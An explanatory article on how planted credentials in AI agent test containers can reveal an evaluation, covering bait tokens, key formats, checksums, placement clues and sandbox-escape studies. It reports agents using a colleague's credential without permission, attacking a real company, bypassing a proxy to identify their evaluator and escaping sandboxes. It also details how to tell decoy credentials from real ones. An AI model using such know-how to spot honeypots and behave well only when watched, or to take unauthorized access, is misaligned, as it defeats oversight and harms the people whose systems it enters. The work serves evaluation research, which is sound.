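# Placeholder and planted credentials as giveaways in AI agent evaluations

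## Credentials inside a test container, and how they can reveal the test

A planted credential is a password, key or access token that evaluators put into the environment where they test an AI agent. Many tests of agents that work on a computer include some because real computers contain many of them. Most planted credentials open nothing of value, and an agent that notices this may conclude that the whole situation is staged. The evaluators then observe how the agent behaves when it believes this, which is usually not what they wanted to measure.

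### The agent and its container

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model writes and returns the results to it as text. CAISI (the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation) describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in this way to solve complex problems such as debugging software. The most general of these tools is a shell, a text interface for giving a computer commands. An agent with shell access can list directories, open any file its user account can read, run programs, and send requests over the network if there is one. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, points out that the ability to run code opens many unintended ways of solving a task. It also means that evaluators can control what there is to find but not what the agent looks at.

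Few evaluators want to give an agent that much freedom on a machine they care about, so they run its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is usually a container. A container is a walled-off part of a computer with its own files, settings and network rules, and from the inside it looks like a separate small computer. In Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one setting sends the agent's commands to a Docker container, and the test's author lists the files to put there. In AISI's example, the author supplies a single file, bar.txt, containing the word "hello".

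*SeClaw* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, builds a new container for every run and destroys it afterwards, so that no run can affect the next. Anything specific to such a container is therefore there because somebody chose to include it. A company's server, by contrast, has years of leftovers, such as abandoned scripts, expired keys and several copies of the same settings file.

### Where credentials normally sit

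Programs need credentials to reach databases, cloud services and one another. By custom these lie in a handful of places:

- Environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. One command prints them all. Docker has users of its own agent set their model providers' keys this way, with a line for each key in the shell's start-up file.
- `.env` files, which are text files in a project's folder with lines such as `DB_PASSWORD=...` that the project's code reads at start-up.
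- Configuration files of particular tools, such as `~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud, or `.pgpass` and `.my.cnf` for two common databases. Login keys for other machines have their own folder, `~/.ssh`.
- The command history, a file in which the shell saves what its user has typed, including any password typed as part of a command.

Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a public test suite, hides secrets in all of these except the command history, and also at the internal network address from which a cloud machine fetches its own credentials. Searching such places takes little effort. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes a search done to check that the paper's own sandbox leaked nothing. It covered 20 environment variables, the file in which Linux exposes a program's environment, 12 common credential paths and the folders where secret files tend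 to appear, and it found no credentials. An agent with a shell can run the same search, and an agent debugging a connection problem has a legitimate reason to do so.

### A running example

Suppose evaluators want to know how an agent would behave as a programmer at a payments company. The container simulates a shared development server at a fictional one, and the agent's task is to find out why some customers are refunded twice and fix the code. The container holds three credentials.

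| Credential | Where it lies | What it opens | May the agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | `~/.aws/credentials` | Nothing: the company has no cloud account | Yes, but the task does not call for it |
| Database password | The refund service's `.env` file | A small database that the evaluators run inside the container | Yes, to reproduce the bug |
| Admin token | A colleague's command history | Supposedly, the controls of the live refund system | No |

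The container may also hold a key that the agent needs to reach its own language model and that has nothing to do with the payments company.

### Three jobs a planted credential can have

Running the test requires a key for every call to the model, which usually sits on a provider's servers, and a thief could spend money with that key. Where the agent's software runs inside the container, evaluators therefore tend to give it a dummy key and let a proxy (a relay program outside the container) add the real one. Docker says that the proxy for its own sandboxes intercepts an outgoing request, looks up the matching credential on the user's machine, and overwrites the part of the request that carries the key, so the sandbox holds only a marker value. *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate a computer, also keeps the real model credential in the proxy, and one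 of its set-ups has a local relay that accepts only dummy credentials.

This is good security, but the agent can still see parts of the setup. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and prompted it to learn as much as it could about its deployment. It read its own configuration files and worked out how the institute routed and authenticated its calls to the model. The researchers then added a proxy layer, with dummy keys and addresses, to hide their identity. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to outside services, and read the institute's domain name from their security certificates. An agent asked only to fix a refund bug might never look for these details, but the experiment shows that an agent that does look can learn a lot about its environment.

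The cloud key and, for the most part, the database password are there to make the server look realistic. A payments company's server would look strange without any credentials, so evaluators add files containing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that environments for testing hacking skills commonly include realistic details, and describes one exercise in which the model played an employee of a made-up company.

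The same document describes another exercise in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a set-up mistake had left the container connected to the internet. In four runs the model attacked the real company and extracted credentials, among other things. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar accident with the same testing partner, the firm Irregular, in which a model found credentials on a real site and used them to operate the site. So the hosts and company names around a scenery credential must lead nowhere outside the container, even if they look real from inside.

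The admin token is bait, placed to see whether the agent will use it without permission. Lim and Neo (2026) describe a clear case in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took real sessions of programmers working with a coding agent, cut them off midway, and continued them with a second language model simulating both the user and the computer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to upload its changes and propose them for merging. The server rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. The three models tested each used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned that switching accounts might be risky but did it anyway. When the user objected, it used the colleague's account again to undo the damage.

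Those rates are hard to interpret as a measure of restraint because in some sessions the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential. Lim and Neo accepted this limitation rather than make the planted credential obvious to the agent.

Bait is similar to what computer security calls a canary credential, a decoy key that raises an alert when someone tries it. The blog post *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes seeding decoy servers with these keys to catch thieves. An exercise that orders the agent to break in has no bait, as the term is used here, because the agent may use any password it finds.

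A giveaway is a feature of the environment that is more common in tests than in real use, and any of these credentials can be one. What evaluators can do about it depends on the credential's purpose. A stand-in key does not have to look as if it belongs to the payments company. The simplest fix is to keep it out of the agent's reach, for instance by running the agent's software outside the container and sending only its commands in, as Inspect can do. If a credential that is only scenery looks wrong, such as the cloud key, the evaluators can delete it or copy the format of a real one without changing what the test measures. They cannot delete the admin token, because the measurement depends on it. The token has to look real to the agent until it decides whether to use it, and preferably afterwards if the evaluators also want to know what the agent does with its new powers.

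Making the bait realistic is not enough if everything else in the container is unconvincing. An agent that has recognised the cloud key as a fake will suspect the admin token too.

### Why it matters if the agent notices

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, used the term for both the capability and the tendency to notice, and compared the problem to the Hawthorne effect in psychology, where people behave differently because they know someone is watching. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes benchmarks as useful on the assumption that behaviour under test is informative about behaviour in deployment. If an agent would act differently at a real payments company than at the fictional one in a test, the test result is weak evidence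 of how it would behave in deployment.

An agent that leaves the admin token alone may be respecting the limits of its permission, or it may have recognised the bait and behaved well because it thought it was being watched. An agent that uses the token might do the same at a real company, or it might have decided that the token was fake and that using it could do no harm. The result alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so evaluators can judge the agent to be safer or more dangerous than it is. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an early project on the subject, concluded that a scenario built around bait is useful only if the model believes it is real.

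A model's written comments about its situation are a limited guide to whether it recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues could detect a distinction between tests and ordinary use in the internal activity of six models that hardly ever mentioned it. In the hacking exercises that reached the internet, by contrast, the models' written reasoning often called real systems simulated. Anthropic at first thought this explained the attacks, but its later assessment found that the reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Experiments have produced differing results on how much awareness of a test changes behaviour.

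### Text, placement and response

An agent can learn that a credential is fake by reading it, checking where it is stored, or trying to use it.

The text of a credential is the easiest thing to check. If the payments company's cloud key reads "your-api-key-here", an agent can tell that it is a placeholder without investigating. Other faults are subtler. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), which deals with agents that leak credentials, lists a decoy's prefix, length, randomness and checksum (characters computed from the rest of the key) as features that can expose it. Models do notice invented values. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) reports that agents in a simulation of a crew's life support noticed placeholder crew names and treated them as evidence of a test. After the researchers corrected these and several other cues, the agents stopped describing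 their environment as a simulation in their reports, but because so much changed at once, it is unclear how much the names contributed. Kimi K3, one of the models that Lim and Neo tested, remarked that an invented version identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". Such remarks were rare, as only five of their 900 sessions contained any hint of suspicion and none contained an outright statement of it.

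Placement covers a credential's location and everything around it. *PHANTOM* (2026), a system for generating decoys, is based on the observation that real credentials are deeply embedded in their organisation's context, while decoys made from a template are not. The admin token could be flawless as a string and still look wrong if the colleague's command history contained nothing else, or if it mentioned servers that appear nowhere in the company's code. The problem grows when a language model makes up the whole environment, because files invented from scratch "often contain tells", according to *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). AISI warns that an empty environment can also suggest a test.

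The response to a credential can also reveal the test. The database password works because the evaluators run a real database, but the cloud key cannot work in the same way. In a sealed container, a request to Amazon gets either no answer or one from a program that the evaluators wrote to imitate Amazon. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* calculates that if m real credentials and k decoys are in view and an intruder picks one at random, the chance of picking a decoy is k/(m+k). With one credential that works and two that do not, as at the payments company, that chance is two in three. But the formula assumes that the intruder cannot tell them apart. If there are clues to which credential works, the chance can fall sharply, however well the decoys are written.

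The order of events also matters for bait. The agent can read the admin token without deciding whether to use it. Trying the token is what the evaluators want to record, so a strange response comes too late to influence that first attempt. The cloud key is the greater risk to the test, because an agent may properly run a harmless command to check which Amazon account the key belongs to. If the answer is wrong, the agent has a clue that it is being tested before it opens the colleague's command history.

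## Placeholder keys and default passwords: what the text of a credential reveals

An agent that opens the refund service's `.env` file reads every value in it before it can try any of them. People would call several quite different kinds of value "fake", and they support different conclusions:

- A placeholder stands where a credential would go and makes no pretence of working, like `your-api-key-here`.
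- A documentation example is a value that an issuer prints in its manual to show what its credentials look like. It has roughly the right form and normally opens nothing.
- A test-mode key is a genuine key that an issuer creates for its own practice system. It works, but only there.
- A default password is one that software ships with or that developers set by habit, and it may really work. The instructions for Truffle Security's *TruffleHog*, a program that searches files for leaked credentials, include a sample login with the username `admin` and the password `admin`.
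- A random dummy is a string of random characters that no service ever issued. It may follow the format of a real key or ignore it.

These are kinds of text, and they don't map one-to-one to the purposes a planted credential can serve. For example, a stand-in key could be a placeholder or a random dummy, because the proxy replaces it either way.

The text of a credential does not always show whether it is a placeholder or a default password. `changeme` is a placeholder if nobody ever set it as a password, and a default password if some database accepts it. An agent that assumes every careless-looking value is a placeholder will sometimes be wrong, and may log in to a real database it thought did not exist.

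### Two hard cases

The administrator account in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is named `postgres`. Developers who run PostgreSQL on their own laptops often make the password `postgres` too. That password looks as careless a choice as `changeme`, but it opens a real database, so it is a default password. This is true even if the database holds only invented customers, because the definition depends on whether the password works, not on what it protects. Evaluators could use the same username and password for the imaginary payments company's database in their container, and an agent would learn almost nothing from them about whether the company exists.

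The other awkward case is a test-mode key in a file labelled production. Stripe processes card payments for other businesses. According to its *API keys*, secret keys start with `sk_test_` for its practice system and `sk_live_` for real payments. An `sk_test_` key in a file named `.env.production` is still a test-mode key, and the mismatch might mean that an evaluator pasted in the wrong sample.

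But following Stripe's instructions for going live produces the same file. Developers first move the test key out of their code and into the server's secret store or an environment variable, check that the application still works, and only then switch to the live key. A company halfway through that process has a test key on its production server. The key would be much stranger if the agent's task said that this service had been refunding real customers twice, because Stripe only simulates refunds made with a test key, and the card networks process nothing.

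### Telltale words and published samples

The easiest clue to spot is a word such as "changeme", "example", "dummy" or "your". AWS, Amazon's cloud service, deliberately puts one in its sample credentials, which consist of an ID that works like a username and a secret that works like a password. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* gives the ID `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` and a secret that ends in `EXAMPLEKEY`. Both otherwise look real, with the usual 20 characters in the ID and 40 in the secret.

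AWS also shows the pair in a sample credentials file, the file that holds the cloud key in the running example. Evaluators in a hurry could copy the whole sample into the container, including a session token (an extra value that temporary keys need) with the word "truncated" in the middle.

Other sample keys contain no word that marks them as samples. Stripe has printed `sk_test_BQokikJOvBiI2HlWgH4olfQ2` in a sample command, and the characters after the prefix look arbitrary, so a reader has to know the string already or look it up to recognize it. It is both a documentation example and a test-mode key. Stripe's documentation also shows logged-in readers their own test keys, so a key copied from it may be a working one that belongs to the person who copied it.

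### Prefixes, length and alphabet

Many issuers start their keys with a few fixed characters so that people and programs can recognise them. Stripe's prefixes show the type of key and whether it can move real money. AWS's *Programmatic access with Amazon security credentials* explains that `AKIA` marks a long-term key and `ASIA` a temporary one. An `ASIA` key is incomplete without a session token, which somebody inventing a credentials file could easily leave out.

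Until 2021, the code-hosting service GitHub issued tokens that were strings of 40 hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), which GitHub describes as indistinguishable from other data such as the fingerprints that software computes for files. GitHub's *Authentication token format updates are generally available* (2021) announced a larger alphabet and a prefix for each type of token, such as `ghp_` for a personal access token. A 40-character hexadecimal value labelled as a GitHub token is therefore suspicious in a file that is supposedly a month old, but it would be right in an abandoned script from 2019.

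Wrong lengths are common even in text by people who know the subject. Adobe's *Uncovering the hidden identities within AWS access keys*, an article about decoding AWS key IDs, uses the example `AKIAEXAMPLE123456`, which has 17 characters instead of the 20 in a real ID. One of AWS's own command-line examples includes a version of its sample secret with a stray "z", which makes it 41 characters long instead of 40.

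The digit 1 is a second fault in Adobe's dummy. After the prefix, AWS key IDs use Base32, which contains only capital letters and the digits 2 to 7. AWS's pages on access keys show samples but don't explain the encoding, which outsiders worked out. Leon (2024), in *Research Uncovers AWS Account Numbers Hidden in Access Keys*, interviewed Tal Be'ery, who found that the first characters encode the owner's account number, which can help a thief recognise a decoy.

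Many carelessly invented key IDs contain characters that Base32 doesn't use. If someone picks the last 16 characters at random from the 26 capital letters and ten digits, each character has a 32 in 36 chance of being in Base32, so the chance that all 16 are is (32/36)^16, or about 15%. The other 85% of such IDs contain at least one 0, 1, 8 or 9, the four digits Base32 excludes.

This test is good but not perfect. AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* gives another sample ID, `AKIAI44QH8DHBEXAMPLE`, which contains an 8. WithSecure Labs' *A bitwise analysis of AWS access key identifiers* found that the rule for extracting the account number fails for an older generation of IDs. An agent that strictly applied today's rules could misjudge a genuine old key.

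### Too little randomness, and too much order

Real keys come out of random number generators, and invented ones often don't look like it. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. For a string in which the i-th distinct character makes up a share p_i of the whole, it is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

in bits per character. A string of one repeated letter scores 0, and a string of n characters that are all different scores log₂ n, the highest possible for that length. TruffleHog can filter its findings this way, and its instructions suggest starting with a cut-off of 3.0. Applying the formula to some of the strings above gives these values:

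| String | Kind | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| `changeme` | Placeholder or default password | 2.75 |
| `postgres` | Default password | 2.75 |
| `your-api-key-here` | Placeholder | 3.29 |
| `AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE` | Documentation example | 3.68 |
| `0123456789abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz` | Rough imitation of a key | 5.17 |

A cut-off of 3.0 removes `changeme` but lets `your-api-key-here` through. It also removes `postgres`, which may be a working password. The string that lists the digits and the alphabet in order gets the highest score, because the formula uses only how often each character occurs, not their order.

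For comparison, *base62 token*, a small software package for making tokens in GitHub's style, gives a sample whose 36 characters after the prefix score 4.95. This is lower than the ordered string's score because four of the characters occur twice. A program that draws 30 characters at random from the 62 letters and digits will produce a string with no repeats only about once in 5,000 tries. People who type "random" characters tend to avoid repeats, so a long key with no repeats is more suspicious than one with a few.

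GitHub also publishes an entropy figure for its tokens, 178 bits, which measures how hard a token is to guess. It is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens that GitHub could have generated (30 × log₂ 62). It doesn't indicate whether a particular token is real.

### Checksums

A checksum is the clearest sign in a credential's text of whether the credential is fake. When GitHub makes a token, it runs the random part through CRC32, a standard formula that turns any text into a number below 2³². It writes that number in letters and digits, adds leading zeros if needed to reach six characters, and puts the result at the end of the token. Anyone can repeat the calculation. GitHub says one reason for the design is that it can rule out fake tokens without checking its database. According to GitHub, tokens for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript code, end in the same kind of checksum.

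The scanning program *keyhog-scanner 0.5.39* removes the `ghp_` prefix, checks that 36 characters remain, computes the checksum of the first 30 and compares it with the last six. If all 36 characters are random, the chance of passing is 1 in 62⁶, or about 1 in 57 billion.

A reader can spot most made-up tokens without a computer. The last six characters of a genuine token encode a CRC32 value in base 62. Six base-62 characters can represent numbers up to almost 57 billion, but a CRC32 value never exceeds about 4.3 billion. The first of the six counts multiples of 62⁵, about 916 million, so in a genuine token it can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A random letter or digit in that position is wrong 57 times out of 62. The sample from *base62 token* ends in `0mLq17` and passes this test, but a token ending in `uvwxyz` cannot be genuine.

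Passing the checksum test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the formula is public and anybody can attach a correct checksum to 30 random characters. GitHub would reject such a token, but finding that out requires access to GitHub.

### How secret scanners deal with placeholders

Companies run secret scanners over their code to find exposed secrets before thieves do, and placeholders can trigger false alarms that waste people's time. Simple scanners only match a pattern. The one in Trellix's *Amazon Web Services Keys* looks for `AKIA` followed by 16 capital letters or digits and does no further validation. AWS's sample ID matches this pattern, but Adobe's dummy is too short to match.

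Better tools add filters for low entropy or a wrong checksum. TruffleHog also tries the credential, for example by querying Amazon for the account that an AWS key belongs to. It sorts findings into "verified" (the key works), "unverified" (the tool did not confirm that the key works) and "unknown" (the attempt failed, for example because of a network error). Truffle Security says that this eliminates false positives. That is a fair claim for the verified group, but the unverified group still mixes placeholders, random dummies and expired real keys.

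In 2021, GitHub forecast that its new prefixes alone would bring the false-positive rate of its scanning down to 0.5%. That figure concerned strings that resemble GitHub tokens by accident, not deliberate imitations with the right prefix.

An agent can borrow the scanners' offline checks, but it can't use their best method, testing whether a key works, in a sealed container. Every cloud key would come out as "unknown", whether or not it was fake. A scanner also only has to determine whether a key is live, while the agent is trying to tell whether the key was planted for a test. A dead key is weak evidence of that, because most dead keys on a real company's server are there for unrelated reasons.

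### Three versions of the same file

Suppose the evaluators want the refund service's `.env` file to look fuller, so they add a Stripe key and a GitHub token alongside the database password. They could choose the three values with more or less care.

| Line | Placeholders | Rough imitations | Well-formed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DB_PASSWORD` | `changeme` | `Passw0rd123` | 16 random letters and digits |
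| `STRIPE_SECRET_KEY` | `your-stripe-key-here` | `sk_live_1234567890abcdef` | `sk_test_` and 24 random letters and digits |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | `<token>` | `ghp_0123456789abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz` | `ghp_`, 30 random characters and their correct checksum |

In the file of placeholders, the database password `changeme` is a default password, although it looks like a placeholder, because the evaluators set it as the real password of the working database. The other two lines are what a developer leaves by copying a template and never filling it in, which happens at real companies. If the agent is suspicious, it should be because the Stripe line conflicts with the story. This service is supposed to have sent refunds through Stripe, and it could not have done so with `your-stripe-key-here`. If nothing in the task depends on Stripe, the line is nearly harmless.

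The rough imitations are probably the worst choice, although they took more effort. The GitHub token has the right prefix, length and character set, but its characters run in order and its checksum is impossible. The Stripe key has a prefix for live keys, although the server is meant for development, and the rest is the digits from 1 to 0 followed by the start of the alphabet. A developer might write strings like these in an automated test of the company's own code, where they only need the right format. In the settings of a service that is supposedly running, they suggest that somebody wanted a reader to think a fake key was real, and an evaluator is an obvious candidate.

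The text of the well-formed values gives away very little. The Stripe key is the kind a development server should have, and the GitHub token passes every offline check. Generating the token takes a few lines of code, and *base62 token* supplies the recipe, so evaluators have no good reason to use the rough version. But all three lines now look like the output of one generator, whereas a real file often mixes a random key with a password that a colleague made up in 2020. Also, neither the Stripe key nor the GitHub token will work if the agent tries it.

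The cloud key in `~/.aws/credentials` also needs to be well formed. A well-formed key has an ID made up of `AKIA` and 16 characters from the Base32 alphabet, and a 40-character secret, with no "EXAMPLE" in either.

### Why a language model could notice

Language models learn from internet text, which often repeats sample keys. AWS publishes its sample pair on several of its own pages, and the pair also appears in Dell's *Live Optics*, Netgate's *AWS Access Keys* and Trellix's page on its scanner. A real secret should appear nowhere in public, so if a model recognizes a long random-looking string, the string is likely a sample. Such recognition helps most with strings such as Stripe's, which contain no telltale word and which most human readers would not recognize as samples.

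Models are less reliable at judging length. They process text in chunks of several characters, so they can easily mistake a 41-character secret for a 40-character one at a glance. But an agent with a shell can count the characters with one command and compute a CRC32 checksum in a few lines of Python, both without a network connection.

Some models already make harder checks than these. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking exercises in which another model made up the results of every command. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 inspected the certificate that a website uses to prove its identity and decided that the GitHub it had reached must be real, because no test could possess a genuine certificate. It was wrong, because the certificate was part of the simulation. In another run, Anthropic's Opus 5 reasoned that the successful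 verification might itself be simulated. The same caution applies to checksums. An agent can trust the result if a real container runs the command, but if a language model writes the output, the result may be made up.

A model's knowledge of formats can also be out of date. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether a real software developer was a character in the exercise. In 12% of the responses, models cited clocks and certificates showing 2026, which was the correct year, as evidence of a simulation. A model that learned GitHub's token format before 2021 would have had equally bad reasons to reject a new token.

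### What models have said about fake-looking credentials

It is hard to find a clear published case of a model citing the text of a key or password as its reason for suspecting a test. The closest is Kimi K3's remark about an invented version identifier, which at least shows that a model will sometimes judge a string by its form and say so in writing.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (Slocum, Palan and colleagues, 2026) describes a counterexample from an imitation of the systems involved in a real break-in by AI agents. One model, GLM 5.2, found the access token `hf_pub_exgym_ro`, which looks like a label typed by a person, with abbreviations for "public" and "read-only", rather than randomly generated text. GLM 5.2 described it as the organisation's read-only token and tried to use it, without mentioning its odd form. In another task, the same model did conclude that it was in a benchmark, but it cited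 a broken proxy that made the task impossible.

Järviniemi and colleagues collected the bad arguments that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. They illustrate 14 types with quotations from Mythos 5, none of which is about a credential's text. The most common argument was that the developer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. The absence of credentials from the list is only weak evidence, because the question was about a person and the models had no particular reason to mention a key. The arguments do show that models will treat small details in files as evidence of a staged environment, and a key that reads `EXAMPLE` is a better clue than most of the ones they used.

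Researchers who list the signs of a test haven't singled out credential text either. When Kissane and colleagues studied how a judge model told tests from real sessions, they counted four signs: a transcript that was "too clean", unrealistic user behaviour, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. They chose these by skimming the judge's reasoning, so they may have missed rarer signs. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a tool in which one model invents scenarios to test another, lists "obviously planted honeypots" among the cues that evaluators can avoid. That phrase covers all kinds of bait, which may be obvious because of its position or timing. The revised scenarios also use more specific and varied names, which addresses a related problem, but Anthropic did not measure the effect of names or credentials separately.

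In the best-known remark of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening" (Fortune, 2025). A clumsy scenario prompted the remark, not a password. Anthropic's document describing the model also covers its internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how researchers found internal features that grew stronger during alignment training, some of them associated with "fake or suspicious content". It is unknown whether a fake key activates those features.

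There is slightly better evidence that models treat a credential as real when it is well formed. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reproduces hidden reasoning from real user sessions. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 noted with alarm that a user had pasted their "actual API key" into the conversation. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled a user's token "Valid", apparently because of how it looked. Neither session was a test, and both models may well have been right. Evaluators who fill a container with well-formed dummy credentials are relying on models to respond the same way, but two examples can't show how reliably they do.

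Remarks about fake keys may be scarce because models seldom detect them, because models detect them without mentioning it, or because nobody has searched the transcripts for such remarks. The last explanation is a serious possibility, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs in Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking exercises, and those runs could contain many uncounted comments on individual strings.

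## Conveniently exposed secrets: what the placement reveals

A few lines of code can give every credential at the payments company the correct format. A plausible location is harder to fake, because the agent can compare it with everything else in the container.

Suppose the evaluators move the admin token to a file called `refund_admin_token.txt` in the refund service's project folder. The token is correctly formatted, so its text gives no sign that it was planted. But the agent's task is about refunds, the file is in the first folder the agent will open, the token grants the one permission the agent lacks, and no program on the server reads the file. A human programmer who found the file there would also wonder who had left it and why.

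Call an exposed secret convenient if it meets three conditions:

1. It lies where the task will lead the agent.
2. It unlocks just what the agent lacks.
3. It has no other reason to be there.

The database password meets the first two conditions, but it isn't convenient in this sense because the refund service needs it to start. Old, forgotten keys often meet the third, and real servers are full of them, but they seldom fit the job someone is doing. The combination looks suspicious, but even that can happen by accident, for instance if a colleague worked on the same bug last week and left a token in the same folder.

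The token's original place, a colleague's command history, is better than the text file because people do type tokens into commands, so the token has a reason to be there. But an agent fixing a refund bug may never open that history.

### Clues in the surroundings

An agent with a shell can check most of the following in a command or two:

- No code uses the key. Programs usually fetch a credential by its name, so the agent can search the project for that name. The cloud key is a partial exception, because Amazon's software libraries look in `~/.aws/credentials` by default and no line of code has to mention the file. But the code would still have to call some Amazon service, and code written for a company with no cloud account probably doesn't.
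- The file has no history of edits. Most software projects use Git, a program that records who changed which line and when. A genuine settings file grows over months, while evaluators who write one in an afternoon may save it as a single change.
- The machine holds a single secret and little else. If the admin token is the only credential on a server with a dozen files, the agent hardly needs to examine it.
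- The file dates all match the build. Evaluators often assemble a container shortly before the test, and the files they write into it carry that date. A shared server that a team has supposedly used for years should have files from all of those years.
- A note points to the key. A file of project notes might mention that a colleague's admin token is in her command history, in case refunds get stuck. Evaluators are tempted to add such a note because it makes sure that the agent finds the token.

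Most of these clues have innocent explanations. A missing edit history isn't suspicious for the refund service's `.env` file, because developers are supposed to keep such files out of Git. Many projects keep a template in Git that lists the variables a newcomer must fill in, though, and a secret that is absent from the template is a little odd. Many companies run real services in containers that they rebuild several times a day, so uniform dates are suspicious only on a machine that is supposed to be old. Evaluators can also backdate a file with one command, but that command can't backdate Linux's separate record of when the file's attributes last changed.

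A note may look natural, since people do write careless notes about passwords, but the agent could also read it as permission to use the token. The evaluators would then struggle to say whether an agent that used the token had done anything wrong.

The agent also compares what it finds with its instructions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses the hacking exercises that reached the internet by mistake. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, and Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to question whether the systems it saw were real. The company now advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. The same advice applies to credentials. If the evaluators write "you have no access to the live refund system" and the agent then finds a token for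 that system, either the statement or the token looks wrong. The instruction "Do not touch the live refund system" avoids this conflict because it makes no claim about what the agent can access.

An obviously planted secret does not necessarily mean the agent is being tested. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) describes using honeytokens, pieces of data planted so that any use of them raises an alarm, to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. A company that adopted this method might put a token much like the bait in a test on a real server. A secret's convenient placement is therefore better evidence that someone wants to see who takes it than that the company is fictional.

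### Traces of the host, and the problem with empty machines

An agent can recognise an evaluation even when the credentials don't reveal it. AISI showed OpenClaw only dummy keys, but the agent used other traces to identify the institute and the cloud provider, infer the full name of the employee running the agent, and reconstruct a timeline of the institute's research. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information. It combined these findings with what it already knew about the institute's work and concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation.

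Although this agent was told to investigate, the result shows that the credentials are a relatively weak clue that an agent is being tested. An agent that knows its host is a government institute for testing AI has much better evidence than an odd-looking key could provide.

Evaluators have to add things to the container as well as remove whatever could identify anybody, because emptiness is also a giveaway, as AISI warns. At the payments company, that means adding old scripts, logs, half-finished work and other people's files, each in a plausible place.

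### Siren: useful things just out of bounds

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gave Claude models routine tasks in intentionally weak sandboxes and left something outside each sandbox that would help with the task. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers built 26 sandboxes with five common tools. They made each sandbox's flaw easy to find because they wanted to measure whether a model would choose to leave, not how skilled it was at escaping. The bait was a credential, a file or a dummy copy of a web service.

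Some tasks could not be finished from inside the sandbox. The scenarios also contained tempting text that urged the model to search thoroughly, stressed the stakes or added urgency. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the researchers used Claude to write and test this text, and AI judges discarded any that was unrealistic or gave permission to leave. A second sandbox, cut off from the outside world, surrounded the first. The combinations produced more than 1,700 scenarios. All six models ran on the same scenarios, without the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's products.

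Siren measures separately whether a model looked or tried to look outside the sandbox, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allowed. The four newest models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or tried to look outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused the bait in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5.1 misused it in 12.7% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Clubic reports that in a typical case the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it, convinced that its task allowed this.

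These rates come from tests that tempt the models, and Anthropic does not offer them as estimates for real use. Counting the steps separately is still useful, because the newest models reached outside at least 13 times as often as they misused anything. A test that recorded only the first step would make them look much more dangerous than one that recorded only the last.

The models often suspected a test. Clubic reports rates of 43% to 67% for the four newest models, and 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that misused the bait least were therefore the ones that most often suspected a test. Suspicion may have made them careful, but their training had also changed, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. In an interview with Wired, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026), O'Rahilly mentioned other experiments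 suggesting that Claude behaves more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. The press coverage does not break the suspicion down by cause, so how much the bait's placement contributed is unknown.

The researchers also varied the instructions and the options open to the model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives these effects:

| Change to the scenario | How often models reached outside |
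|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | Moved by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Describe the sandbox and state six rules | Fell by 68% to 96% of the earlier rate |

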